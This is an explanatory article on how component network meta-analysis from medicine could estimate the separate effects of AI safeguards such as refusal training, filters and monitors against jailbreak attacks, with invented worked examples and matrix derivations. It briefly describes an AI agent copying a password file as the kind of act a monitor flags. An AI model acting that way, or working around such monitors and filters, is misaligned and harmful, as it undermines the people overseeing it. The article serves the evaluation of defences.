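# Estimating the separate effect of each AI safeguard from studies that test different bundles

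## What is the problem, and why does simple subtraction not solve it?

Component network meta-analysis is a statistical method from medicine for estimating what each part of a combined treatment contributes. It combines trials that compared different combinations of parts, and it can sometimes estimate the effect of a part that no trial gave to patients on its own. AI developers have much the same problem. They protect a large language model (a program that answers requests in ordinary language) with several safeguards at once, and researchers publish papers that each test a different set of safeguards.

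Suppose one team attacks a model protected by a filter, a second team tests a filter together with a monitor, and a third tests refusal training together with a monitor. A developer who already runs a filter reads all three papers to learn what a monitor would add, but no team tested a monitor alone.

### Safeguards, bundles and arms

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines requests such as one for a nerve-agent recipe. A filter is a separate check that blocks a request or a response, for example a classifier that stops the nerve-agent question before the model receives it. A monitor reads text, actions or the model's internal activations and flags harm. For example, a second model might read an AI agent's commands and alert staff when the agent copies a password file. If the flag automatically stops the action, the monitor is also acting as a filter, so the two categories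 can overlap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, divides safeguards more finely, into safety training, input filtering and transformation, intervention while the model generates text, internal-state monitoring and output verification. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use "guardrails" only for the external mechanisms, which excludes refusal training.

Each of these safeguards is a component, one separable part of a defence. A bundle is the set of components present together. An arm is one tested condition within a study, such as a model with a filter, and a contrast is the difference in outcome between two arms of the same study.

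Studies usually measure how well safeguards work by the attack success rate, where a lower rate means better protection. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), calculates it as the number of jailbroken conversations divided by the total number of conversations. The rate depends heavily on who or what judges whether a conversation was jailbroken.

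### What goes wrong with subtraction

Here are invented results for the three papers, each of which also includes an arm with no safeguards.

| Paper | Bundle tested | Attack success, no safeguards | Attack success, with the bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter paper | Filter | 24% | 12% |
| Filter-and-monitor paper | Filter + monitor | 80% | 20% |
| Refusal-and-monitor paper | Refusal training + monitor | 50% | 5% |

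Subtracting the results of the two papers that include a filter does not isolate the monitor's effect. Twenty minus 12 is 8, which would mean that the monitor lets through eight more attacks in every hundred, and that is almost certainly wrong. The two undefended models already differ by 56 points, because the teams used different models, attacks or grading methods. The 8 points combine the monitor's effect with those differences, and the 20% and 12% figures are not enough to separate them.

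Differences in grading alone can be larger than any plausible effect of a safeguard. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks written in low-resource languages in more than one way. The mean success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model graded under stricter instructions. Someone who compared one arm from a keyword-graded paper with another from a model-graded paper could mistake a 93-point difference in grading for the effect of a safeguard.

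Contrasts within a paper behave much better. In the filter paper the filter cut attack success from 24% to 12%, that is, by half. In the filter-and-monitor paper the bundle cut it from 80% to 20%, to a quarter. Both arms of each paper faced the same model, attacks and grader, so a grader that counts too many answers as harmful inflates both figures, and a good part of the inflation drops out of the comparison. Now suppose the filter would also have halved attack success in the filter-and-monitor paper. It would have brought 80% down to 40%, and the monitor gets the credit for the rest, from 40% to 20%. So the monitor halves what the filter lets through, where naive subtraction had it doing harm. (This works in ratios. One could work in percentage points instead, and the choice matters a good deal once safeguards are stacked.)

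That assumption matters because a contrast removes only what raises or lowers both arms alike, not differences in how well the safeguard itself works. For example, a filter that halves the success of crude attacks may do very little against clever ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which covers seven language models, warns that a defence tested on one model "may behave dramatically differently on another".

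The refusal-and-monitor paper reports a tenfold drop in attack success from refusal training and the monitor together, and none of its arms tests either safeguard alone. But if the monitor halves attack success there too, refusal training must account for the remaining fivefold drop. Component network meta-analysis applies this reasoning systematically to many papers at once and puts error bars on the estimates.

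### Comparing through a common comparator

Medical statisticians faced the problem of scattered comparisons long ago. Their basic tool, ordinary meta-analysis, averages the results of trials that all measured the same contrast, such as a drug against a placebo, and gives more weight to the more precise trials. It would work well for the developer if twenty teams had each tested a filter with and without a monitor, but no team in the imagined literature has done so.

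When nobody has compared two treatments directly, an indirect comparison can stand in. Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Undertaking network meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook that the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane publishes for its reviewers, explain it with advice on weight loss. Some trials compare a dietitian (A) with a doctor (B), and others compare a dietitian with a nurse (C). No trial compares the doctor with the nurse, yet all else being equal

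$$\text{benefit of B over C} = \text{benefit of B over A} + \text{benefit of A over C}.$$

As a made-up example, if the doctor's patients lose 2 kg less than the dietitian's, and the dietitian's lose 3 kg more than the nurse's, then the doctor's patients should lose 1 kg more than the nurse's. This indirect estimate is less precise than either direct estimate because their variances add. If each direct estimate has a standard error of 0.5 kg, the indirect estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 kg.

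The handbook chapter also says that pooling all the doctor arms, pooling all the nurse arms and comparing the two pooled groups is an approach that "should not be used". The comparison loses the benefit of randomisation, the assignment of patients by lot that makes the groups within one trial alike. Subtracting 12% from 20% is the same mistake. AI researchers do not usually randomise anything, but they can send identical attack prompts through both arms, which protects a comparison at least as well. That protection is also lost when the arms come from different papers.

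An indirect comparison depends on an assumption that statisticians call transitivity. The dietitian has to be the same sort of comparator in both sets of trials. If patients saw the dietitian weekly in the trials against doctors and monthly in the trials against nurses, the sum is no longer a valid estimate of the difference between doctors and nurses. The same problem arises if one set of trials enrolled moderately obese people and the other severely obese people, and severity changes how well advice works. For safeguards, the equivalents of severity are the model under attack and the strength of the attacks.

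Standard network meta-analysis extends this from three treatments to many. Each treatment is a node, each direct comparison is a line, and one model fits all the evidence together. With *n* treatments, the model estimates only *n* − 1 effects, each treatment against a chosen reference, because every other comparison follows by subtraction. Chaimani and colleagues show a network of four treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding, in which trials had covered four of the six possible pairs. No trial had compared hysterectomy with the second-generation non-hysteroscopic techniques, but the model estimated that the odds of being dissatisfied a year later were 0.45 times as high after hysterectomy as after those techniques, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.82. Where trials do exist for a pair, analysts can check the direct estimate against the indirect one, although the tests for disagreement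 have low power, so finding no disagreement is weak reassurance.

### The sealed bundle

*Network meta‐analysis of multicomponent interventions* (Rücker, Petropoulou and Schwarzer, 2019) describes the standard approach to network meta-analysis, which makes every distinct combination of treatments a separate node. Applied to safeguard papers, this approach would treat "filter + monitor" and "refusal training + monitor" as unrelated, so the model could not use the fact that both include a monitor. It could rank the tested bundles but could not estimate the effect of an untested one.

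The number of nodes also grows fast with the number of safeguards. Three safeguards make seven possible bundles, and ten make 1,023. *A review of methods for addressing components of interventions in meta-analysis* (Petropoulou, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of trials of psychotherapy for panic disorder. A team had identified 12 components in the treatments, including breathing retraining and muscle relaxation, and the trials contained 51 distinct interventions, 49 of them combinations. Treating each intervention as its own node means estimating 50 separate effects, most of them from very little data. The network was also split into three pieces with no trial linking them, and a standard analysis cannot compare treatments in different pieces. However, the pieces shared components, so a model that estimates the effects of components can use the shared ones to reconnect the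 network.

### Lumping, regression and the move to components

The opposite response to having too many bundles is to treat them all as one, which statisticians call lumping. Caldwell and Welton (2016), in *Approaches for synthesising complex mental health interventions in meta-analysis*, illustrate this with a Cochrane review of psychological treatment for people with coronary heart disease. The reviewers compared "any psychological intervention" with usual care in the eleven trials that had measured depression. Depression scores fell by 0.18 of a standard deviation (95% interval 0.12 to 0.24), a modest benefit. But 75% of the variation between trials reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average combined treatments with quite different effects. Splitting the trials into individual and group therapy explained none of this variation, as the share was 77% in one subset and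 86% in the other.

Lumping shows whether this sort of intervention works in general, which might be what a policymaker wants to know when deciding whether to require safeguards at all. It doesn't help a clinician choose a therapy or the developer evaluate a filter.

Meta-regression gets closer to separating the effects by using the presence or absence of each component to explain differences in trial results. Petropoulou and colleagues applied it to trials that added psychotherapy to antidepressants for panic disorder. Patients who also received cognitive-behavioural therapy were 1.46 times as likely to respond as those on antidepressants alone; the figure was 1.14 for behaviour therapy and 1.10 for psychodynamic and other therapies. The intervals overlapped heavily, and the differences between therapies could easily have been chance (p = 0.49). Meta-regression is often criticised for low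 power. It also works best when every trial uses the same control, and it becomes awkward when trials compare one active treatment with another. Safeguard research could run into the same difficulty, since a team can compare two defended systems without reporting results for an undefended one.

Welton, Caldwell and colleagues (2009), in *Mixed Treatment Comparison Meta-Analysis of Complex Interventions*, combined the two ideas by entering components as explanatory variables in a network. Rücker and colleagues credit them with the first models of this kind. They returned to the heart patients, updated the Cochrane search and sorted the content of the treatments into educational, behavioural, cognitive, relaxation and support components, alongside usual care. Most of the treatments were mixtures, so they asked whether treatments with a particular component work, rather than whether psychological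 treatment works. In their additive model, the behavioural component reduced depression by an estimated 0.24 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.42). The estimated reduction for the cognitive component was slightly larger, at 0.26, but its interval just crossed zero.

Caldwell and Welton report that the unexplained variance between trials was 0.03 in the component analysis, compared with 0.11 when they had grouped the same kind of treatments by broad type of therapy. We would expect lower variance if components are the right way to divide the treatments, but the updated search may have brought in different trials, which could also explain some of the difference.

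Splitting treatments into components can also give misleading estimates. *Emergent approaches to the meta-analysis of multiple heterogeneous complex interventions* (Melendez-Torres, Bonell and Thomas, 2015) compares the component approach to a synthetic factorial trial, meaning an experiment that switches each ingredient on and off in combination. The comparison holds only if the list of components covers every active ingredient. If one is missing, the model may assign its effect to whatever component tends to accompany it. This could happen with AI systems if a team tests its own monitor on a commercial model without knowing that the provider already runs a filter.

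### The question for AI safeguards

Research on stacked safeguards is young. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for attacking the model alone and neglecting the filters usually deployed with it. In September 2026, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) described itself as, to its authors' knowledge, the first systematic study of defence combinations. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) attributes protection to individual defences within a single experiment, but acknowledges that its design cannot distinguish interactions from additive effects. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) measures layered jailbreak defences in a separate experiment.

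*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language-model safety, declines to pool effects across incompatible outcomes and gives a narrative synthesis instead. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a network meta-analysis of AI safeguards, whether standard or component-based. What follows is therefore about a proposal to estimate separate effects for refusal training, filters and monitors from contrasts already published. In medicine, component network meta-analysis usually starts by assuming that the effects of components add up. Reviewers often assume this without much thought, according to Thomas, Petticrew and colleagues (2024) in *Intervention complexity*, even though components may well strengthen or weaken one another.

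## How does the model estimate a component that was never tested alone?

The additive model assumes that each component has a single effect and that the effect of a bundle is the sum of its components' effects. *Analysing complex interventions using component network meta-analysis* gives the example of a symptom score. If component A lowers the score by 2 points and component B lowers it by 1, the two together should lower it by 3. Each published contrast then gives an equation in the component effects, and together these equations may determine the effect of a component that nobody tested alone.

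The developer's three papers are a small case. Write R for refusal training, F for the filter and M for the monitor, and measure each contrast as a log risk ratio, the natural logarithm of one arm's attack success rate divided by the other's. More negative numbers mean more protection, and effects that multiply as ratios add up as logarithms. (Whether stacked safeguards really combine this way is a separate matter.) The filter cut attack success from 24% to 12%, a ratio of 0.5, and the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693. The filter and monitor together gave a ratio of 0.25, or −1.386, and refusal training with the monitor gave 0.1, or −2.303. So

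$$F = -0.693, \qquad F + M = -1.386, \qquad R + M = -2.303.$$

Subtracting the filter's effect from the filter-and-monitor result leaves M = −0.693, and subtracting that from the last result leaves R = −1.61. These are the logarithms of the halving and the fivefold drop described earlier.

### The two matrices

Substitution stops working once there are dozens of papers that partly disagree. Rücker and colleagues organise the same calculation with two matrices. Matrix **B** records which arms each study compared. It has a row for each contrast and a column for each distinct bundle, with 1 for one arm, −1 for the arm it is compared with, and 0 elsewhere. Matrix **C** records what the bundles contain, with a row for each bundle, a column for each component, and a 1 wherever the component is present. For the developer's papers, with the bundles in the order F, F+M, R+M, no safeguards, and the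 components in the order R, F, M,

$$
B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&-1\\0&1&0&-1\\0&0&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad
C=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
X=BC=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Multiplying B by C gives the design matrix **X**. Each row of B subtracts one row of C from another, so each row of X shows which components differ between the two arms of a study. An entry is 1 if only the first arm has the component, −1 if only the second arm has it, and 0 if both or neither do. Here the second arm is always an undefended model, whose row in C is all zeros, so X lists what each bundle contains.

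Components in both arms cancel because each contributes 1 − 1 = 0. A trial of A+B+C against A+B+D estimates the difference between C and D, as Petropoulou and colleagues note in their review, and a trial of E+C against E+D estimates the same difference. The cancellation relies on additivity, so it is valid only if adding a monitor changes the log risk ratio by the same amount whatever else the bundle contains.

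Let **d** be the column of observed contrasts and **β** the column of unknown component effects. The model is d = Xβ plus sampling error, and the weighted least squares estimate is

$$\hat\beta=(X^{\top}WX)^{+}X^{\top}Wd .$$

**W** is a diagonal matrix of weights, each equal to one over the squared standard error of a contrast, so precise studies count for more. The formula picks the component effects that bring the predicted contrasts as close as possible to the observed ones, measured by the weighted sum of squared gaps. The product XᵀWd adds up the evidence on each component, with its sign and weight. The matrix XᵀWX records how much evidence there is on each component and how far the components overlap, and multiplying by its inverse separates them. (The superscript + is a generalised inverse. It equals the ordinary inverse when one exists and still returns something when none does, which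 causes trouble below.)

### Three studies with no arm in common

The developer's papers were easy because all three included an undefended arm. Here are three invented studies that share no arm at all.

| Study | Arms | Attack success | Log risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-alone study | R against F+M | 22% against 6% | 1.3 |
| Filter-alone study | F against R+M | 33% against 6% | 1.7 |
| Monitor-alone study | R+F against M | 20% against 27% | −0.3 |

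Each safeguard stands alone in one arm, but always opposite the other two, so no study isolates what it does. Rücker and colleagues use this pattern, with components A, B and C, to show that the model can work on disconnected evidence. The design matrix and the equations are

$$
X=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-1\\-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{aligned}R-F-M&=1.3\\ F-R-M&=1.7\\ R+F-M&=-0.3\end{aligned}
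$$

Adding the equations from the refusal-alone and filter-alone studies cancels R and F, leaving −2M = 3.0, so M = −1.5. Substituting this value turns the refusal-alone equation into R − F = −0.2 and the monitor-alone equation into R + F = −1.8. Adding those two gives 2R = −2.0, so R = −1.0 and F = −0.8.

| Safeguard | Log risk ratio | Failure-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | −1.0 | 0.37 |
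| Filter | −0.8 | 0.45 |
| Monitor | −1.5 | 0.22 |

These figures imply that a monitor lets through 22 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. No study tested all three safeguards together, but adding their separate effects gives −3.3, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.037. If half of all attacks succeed against the undefended model, fewer than 2 in 100 should succeed against the full bundle.

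These are effects relative to an undefended model, but none of the six arms was undefended. The studies measured differences among defended models, and the additive model extrapolates from those differences to an undefended one. Suppose that the first safeguard added to a model, whichever it was, also stopped a batch of crude attacks. All six arms would share that benefit, so it would cancel from every contrast. The estimates would still be −1.0, −0.8 and −1.5, but each safeguard alone would have a larger effect than that on an undefended model. Davies and Higgins (2024), in *A complex meta-regression model to identify effective features of interventions*, addressed this problem in a review of nearly 250 trials of obesity prevention in children by giving their model a separate constant for receiving any intervention at all. Trials without a control arm help estimate only the differences between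 the interventions they compared, not that constant.

### Standard errors and disagreement between studies

The standard errors come from the same matrices, since the estimated covariance of the component effects is (XᵀWX)⁺. In the three-study example, suppose every contrast has a standard error of 0.2, which would take roughly 480 attacks per arm in the refusal-alone study. The monitor's effect is minus half the sum of the refusal-alone and filter-alone contrasts, so its variance is (0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.02 and its standard error is 0.14. The other two components have the same standard error. These estimates are more precise than the contrast from any one study because each component appears in all three studies. For the monitor, the 95% interval on the ratio scale runs from 0.17 to 0.29.

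The errors in the component estimates are correlated because each study contributes to two of the three estimates, and here an error in a study shifts both in the same direction. Adding the effects therefore gives the full bundle a standard error of 0.35, compared with 0.24 if the errors were independent. The bundle's estimated ratio is 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.073. Calculating an interval for a bundle therefore requires the covariances of the component estimates as well as their standard errors.

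With three studies and three unknowns, the model fits perfectly whatever the results. If a faulty grader had shifted the monitor-alone contrast by 0.4, the estimates for refusal training and the filter would each have shifted by 0.2, and the output would not have revealed the error. Suppose a fourth study compares F+M with F and finds −1.1, again with a standard error of 0.2. The filter cancels, so this is a direct estimate of the monitor's effect, and it disagrees with the earlier estimate of −1.5. No set of effects now satisfies all four equations. Weighted least squares gives M = −1.37, which is closer to the earlier estimate because that estimate had half the variance. R moves to −0.93 and F to −0.73 because both were calculated from M, even though the new study contains no information about either.

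Some of the disagreement could be chance, and some could be real differences between studies, which attacked different models with different prompts. A common-effect model allows only for chance. A random-effects model gives each study its own true effect, scattered around the additive prediction. In the notation used here, and for studies with two arms, Davies and Higgins's set-up is

$$d_i\sim N(\delta_i,\,v_i),\qquad \delta_i\sim N(x_i\beta,\,\tau^2),$$

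where *vᵢ* is the sampling variance of study *i*, *xᵢ* is its row of X, and τ² is the between-study variance.

To estimate τ², Rücker and colleagues compare the weighted sum of squared gaps, called Q, with the value that chance alone would produce on average. In the four-study example, Q is 2.67, while chance alone would give about 1 because there is one more equation than unknowns. Dividing the excess of 1.67 by each study's weight of 25 gives τ² = 0.067. The model adds this to every study's variance and runs the regression again. Because all four studies had equal weights, the estimates don't change, but the interval for the monitor's ratio widens from 0.20–0.32 to 0.18–0.37.

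A variance estimated from one spare equation is unreliable, but the calculation then treats it as exact. Random effects also only widen the intervals, so if most of the studies used weak attacks, the average still reflects weak attacks. The statistical model also usually assumes that τ² is the same for every comparison, which might be unrealistic when some studies vary the AI model's training and others only swap a filter.

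Studies with several arms need one more adjustment. A paper that tests four defences contributes six pairwise contrasts, but only three are independent, since the rest can be calculated from those by subtraction. Rücker and colleagues include all six but reduce their weights, because otherwise papers with many arms would count for far too much.

### When the answer exists

The equations have a unique solution, and so a unique estimate of every component effect, when the rank of X equals the number of components. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be formed by adding, subtracting or scaling the others. In the three-study example, the rank and the number of components are both three. Having at least as many independent contrasts as components is necessary for a unique solution but doesn't guarantee one.

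Suppose the filter and the monitor always enter and leave together, perhaps because one vendor sells them as a package. The studies compare F+M with no safeguards, R with F+M, and R+F+M with R:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\1&-1&-1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns for F and M are identical and the rank is two. If the package has an effect of −2.3, then F = −0.8 with M = −1.5 fits the data exactly as well as F = −2.3 with M = 0, or even F = +1.0 (a harmful filter) with M = −3.3 (a very effective monitor). Only the sum can be estimated, and more studies of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but will not separate the two effects.

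Adding a study of R+F against F would not help either. It includes a filter without a monitor, but the filter is in both arms, so its effect cancels out. *Component network meta-analysis*, a set of training slides by Tsokani for Cochrane, describes a table that counts how many arms contain each component and each pair of components. The table is useful for spotting components that always appear together, but it counts arms and not contrasts between them, so here it would wrongly suggest that the effects of the filter and monitor can be separated.

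A component that is present in every arm gets no estimate at all. Let every team start from the same refusal-trained model and compare R+F with R, R+M with R, and R+F+M with R+F:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column for R is all zeros. The filter and the monitor have perfectly good estimates, and refusal training could have any effect whatever.

The same thing happens in real medical data. In *Model selection for component network meta-analysis in connected and disconnected networks*, Petropoulou, Rücker and colleagues (2023) took a network of 57 trials of drugs against nausea after surgery and deleted trials to disconnect it in 19 ways. In ten of the disconnected networks, the model could not estimate aprepitant's effect against placebo. The only remaining trial that linked aprepitant to another treatment compared aprepitant plus scopolamine with aprepitant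 alone, so aprepitant's effect cancelled out.

The generalised inverse can hide this because it returns a number even when the data don't determine one. When several solutions fit equally well, it picks the one whose effects have the smallest sum of squares. For the vendor's package, it splits −2.3 equally, giving the filter and the monitor −1.15 each. For refusal training, which is in every arm, it gives an effect of exactly zero with a standard error of zero, which a careless reader could take as proof that refusal training is useless. The function netcomb, which fits the model in the R package netmeta, sets such estimates to missing by default, according to netmeta's *Additive network meta-analysis for combinations of treatments*.

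Partial answers are also common. Without the filter-alone study, the three-study example still gives F = −0.8 (by subtracting one remaining equation from the other) and R − M = 0.5 (by adding them). The model can therefore estimate the filter's effect, but only the difference between refusal training and the monitor. For this two-study case, Rücker and colleagues drop the column for C (here the monitor) and report unique estimates for A versus C and B versus C. The estimate for A versus C is right. The one for B versus C appears to be a mistake, because dropping the column sets C's effect to zero, so the result is the effect of B (here the filter) itself. In this example that would be −0.8, while the real difference between the filter and the monitor is +0.7.

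Wigle, Béliveau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Creating treatment and component hierarchies in component network meta-analysis* that it is harder to determine which relative effects have unique estimates than in standard network meta-analysis, and that a ranking is misleading if it includes effects without unique estimates. Their workflow for producing a ranking lists the estimable effects. For safeguards, that would mean checking the rank of the matrix X before publishing a league table of filters and monitors.

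### Joining separate networks

The three studies in the example form three separate networks of two bundles each, and the component model could join them because R, F and M occur in all three. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* mentions using a component model to analyse four disconnected networks of evidence on treatments for peri-implantitis, an inflammation around dental implants.

Studies that share components do not always determine every component's effect. The netmeta manual page *Additive network meta-analysis for combinations of treatments (disconnected networks)* includes an artificial dataset with six components. Three studies follow the pattern of the example above, with A, B and C. Another study compares D, E and F with one another, which gives only the differences between their effects. A study of A against A+D gives the effect of D, because A cancels, and the differences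 then give the effects of E and F. Without that study, the effects of D, E and F would all be undetermined.

Petropoulou and colleagues used simulations to test how well reconnection works. They generated datasets of 28 trials covering a network of eight treatments, then removed trials to disconnect the network. The average squared errors were much larger in the disconnected networks than in the intact ones, even when the true effects were exactly additive. Some of that increase must come from having fewer trials. More worryingly, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time only when effects were additive and the trials differed little or not at all. In the nausea data, eight of the 19 disconnected versions gave an estimate for aprepitant against placebo that the team judged misleading.

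They recommend reconnecting networks only when there are strong clinical arguments for additivity, and otherwise analysing each piece separately. A disconnected network has no standard analysis to compare with, so nobody can test the additivity assumption used to reconnect it. The method has its weakest support here, and I expect safeguard papers to need reconnecting quite often, because teams pick their own bundles and have no agreed comparator.

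### Fewer numbers to estimate, and predictions for new bundles

The component model's gains are better supported when the network is connected. The model estimates one effect per component instead of one per bundle, so there are fewer effects to estimate and each draws on more data. In the panic-disorder trials described earlier, that means at most 12 effects instead of 50. In Tsokani's example, 46 studies with 43,811 participants tested 27 interventions, built from 14 components, for preventing fractures caused by falls in older people.

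The model also predicts the effect of any bundle whose components have estimates, whether or not the bundle itself was tested. Tsokani adds four component effects from the falls data, 0.51 + 0.17 − 0.31 − 0.31, to get 0.06 for the combination, so the effects nearly cancel out. This is probably the main attraction for a developer, who could use ten component estimates to predict the effects of all 1,023 bundles of ten safeguards.

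Rücker and colleagues' analysis of depression treatments shows how much the predictions depend on additivity. It covered 22 treatments, 18 active components and 93 trials that reported how many patients responded. One trial, with only 34 patients, compared cognitive behavioural therapy plus an SSRI (a common type of antidepressant) with the SSRI alone, and found an implausibly large benefit. In the standard analysis, the odds of responding to the combination were 30.86 times those on placebo (95% interval 4.94 to 192.81). The additive model gave a more plausible 3.91 (2.32 to 6.59), which is the product of the odds ratios for the therapy (2.31) and the drug (1.69).

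The estimate for problem-solving therapy plus an SSRI moved the other way. The standard analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.54 (interval 0.66 to 3.59), and the additive model gave 2.32 (1.52 to 3.53), so the combination now appears clearly better than placebo. But the only trial of the combination, with 151 patients, found a response rate between those for the drug alone and the therapy alone, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The therapy and the drug each look helpful in other trials, and when the model adds their effects, those trials outweigh the one that tested them together. In both cases the interval shrank because the model assumed that the effects add. If they don't, the estimate looks more precise but is wrong. Analysts can relax the assumption by adding interaction terms for chosen pairs of components.

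### Software and the Bayesian versions

Most people who fit these models use netmeta, a free R package, or general Bayesian software. In netmeta, the function netcomb handles connected networks and discomb handles disconnected ones. An analyst supplies the contrasts, their standard errors and the names of the arms, written as "F + M", and the functions use the plus signs to build matrix C. The function netcomplex then calculates the effect of any bundle, and netcomparison calculates the difference between any two bundles.

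The "inactive" setting, which names a component with no effect of its own, needs the most thought. For safeguards, that would be the undefended arm. If the analyst leaves the setting blank, the software treats "no safeguards" as one more component and estimates an effect for it, which changes the point from which the other effects add up. *Bayesian unanchored additive models for component network meta-analysis* (Wigle and Béliveau, 2022) calls this point the anchor and shows that additivity can hold for only one anchor at a time.

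In one of their examples, treatment A is 1.2 better than E, and C is 0.8 better than E. If effects add up from E, the combination A+C is 2.0 better than E. But suppose they add up from B, which is 0.9 better than E. A is 0.3 better than B and C is 0.1 worse, so A+C is 0.2 better than B and 1.1 better than E. The original Bayesian model of Welton and colleagues requires the analyst to choose the treatment that effects add up from, called the anchor. When Wigle and Béliveau simulated data with a different anchor from the analyst's, that model was severely biased, and larger trials did not help. The model of Rücker and colleagues and two new Bayesian models, which all determine the anchor from the data, had little bias. An undefended AI model is a more natural anchor than anything in a drug trial, so choosing it seems reasonable, but it is still an assumption.

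Bayesian versions have two practical advantages when the literature is small and messy. First, they carry the uncertainty about τ² through to the component effects instead of treating one estimate of it as the truth, which matters when there are only a few spare equations. Second, they can model the number of successful attacks in each arm directly, so they need no correction when a strong bundle stops every attack in a test. In that case the bundle's failure rate is zero and the log risk ratio is undefined, so analysts who work with contrasts usually add half a success to each arm, which can noticeably change the result when successes are rare.

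## What does an interaction do to the estimates, and can the data reveal it?

An interaction is the difference between a bundle's effect and the sum of its components' effects. If the model omits it, part of the interaction shifts the component estimates and the rest appears as misfit between the model and the data. The size of each part depends on the mix of comparisons in the studies.

### A monitor tested only behind a filter

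Let A be a filter and B a monitor, and suppose that each has a log risk ratio of −1.2 on an undefended model. Each alone then lets through 30% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the effects added, the pair would come to −2.4 and let through 9%. But the two tend to catch the same attacks, so the interaction is +0.6 and the pair's true effect is −1.8, which lets through 17%. (A positive interaction here means less protection than the sum. Statisticians call that antagonism, and the opposite synergy.)

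Now take two studies, both large enough to ignore chance. One compares A with no safeguards and finds −1.2. The other compares A+B with A and finds −0.6. The additive model cancels A from the second contrast and reports that B = −0.6, but the contrast really measures

$$(A+B+\text{interaction})-A = B+\text{interaction} = -1.2+0.6 = -0.6.$$

So the model's "effect of B" is B's own effect plus the interaction. The model fits both results perfectly, and its output shows no sign of a problem. More studies of the same two comparisons would narrow the interval around −0.6 but wouldn't separate B's effect from the interaction, because two comparisons can't determine three unknowns.

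The estimate of −0.6 is right for a developer who already runs the filter and wants to know what the monitor adds behind it. It is wrong for a developer who plans to run the monitor alone, because it predicts that 55% of attacks will get through when the true figure is 30%. It may also be wrong for developers who add the monitor to refusal training, because it includes an interaction with a filter they don't have.

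The trials of anti-nausea drugs tested vestipitant only in combination with ondansetron. Petropoulou and colleagues point out that the interaction between the two drugs therefore cannot be distinguished from vestipitant's own effect.

A third study compares B with no safeguards and finds B's true effect, −1.2. Two studies now give evidence about B's effect, and they disagree. If they have equal weight, the model's estimate is their average, −0.9.

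| Log risk ratio | Truth | Estimate from two studies | Estimate from three studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| B alone | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| B added to A | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| A+B | −1.8 | −1.8 | −2.1 |

The new study halves the error in the estimate for B alone, but it makes two correct estimates wrong. The model now predicts that the pair lets through 12% of attacks, when the true figure is 17%. If no study had tested the pair, the model would have predicted −2.4, and 1.8 times as many attacks would have got through as the developer expected.

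### The general formula

Suppose the contrasts really follow d = Xβ + Zγ + error, where γ holds the interactions and **Z** has a column for each of them. An entry in Z is 1 if only the first arm of a study contains both components, −1 if only the second arm does, and 0 otherwise. If an analyst fits the additive model without Z, and X has full rank, the estimates are on average

$$E[\hat\beta]=\beta+(X^{\top}WX)^{-1}X^{\top}WZ\,\gamma .$$

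This is the standard result for a regression with an omitted variable. The matrix in front of γ contains the coefficients from regressing the interaction columns on the component columns, so it gives the share of each interaction that each component's estimate includes. With the two studies, A's estimate includes none of the interaction and B's includes all of it. With three equally weighted studies, B's estimate includes half.

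How much of the interaction each estimate includes depends on the weight given to each comparison. If ten papers add the monitor to a filtered model and one equally precise paper tests it alone, B's estimate includes ten elevenths of the interaction and is about −0.65. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the most commonly studied configuration, but readers will take it to describe the monitor in general.

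The interaction can also bias the estimates for components that aren't part of it. If a fourth study compares A+B with a new safeguard C that no other study tests, the model estimates C's effect from its prediction for A+B. That prediction is 0.3 too optimistic, so C looks 0.3 better than it is. Petropoulou and colleagues found the same problem in simulated trials, where a strong interaction between their treatments A and B biased the additive estimate for C against placebo, and one between C and D biased the estimate for A.

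Thorlund and Mills (2012), in *Stability of additive treatment effects in multiple treatment comparison meta-analysis*, simulated the three comparisons of the worked example, with five trials of each and 500 simulated datasets. In their strongest case of antagonism, adding B to A had no effect. As the formula predicts, this did not harm the estimate for A, but B was underestimated and the pair overestimated. In the larger trials, the additive model underestimated B's odds ratio by more than 20% in 21.8% of datasets and overestimated it by more than 20% in 1.4%. The standard model made errors of this size about as often, but in both directions, with B's odds ratio too low in 11.8% of datasets and too high in 13.2%. For the pair against placebo, the additive model was more than 20% too high in 34.6% of datasets, compared with 24.2% for the standard model.

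More evidence made the additive model's intervals less reliable. When Thorlund and Mills simulated trials of all six possible comparisons, the model's 95% intervals for B contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 93% in the sparser network. Extra trials shrink the interval but don't remove the bias, so it narrows around a wrong value.

### Testing for additivity

Rücker and colleagues test additivity by fitting the same data twice. Standard network meta-analysis gives each bundle its own effect, so it can reproduce any pattern that the additive model can, and others besides. Its weighted sum of squared gaps, Q, is therefore never larger than the additive model's, *Q*ₐ. If the effects really add and only chance separates the studies, the difference follows a chi-square distribution,

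$$Q_a-Q\sim\chi^2_{\,n-1-r},$$

where *n* is the number of distinct bundles (counting "no safeguards") and *r* is the rank of X. The degrees of freedom are the number of effects that the additive model saves.
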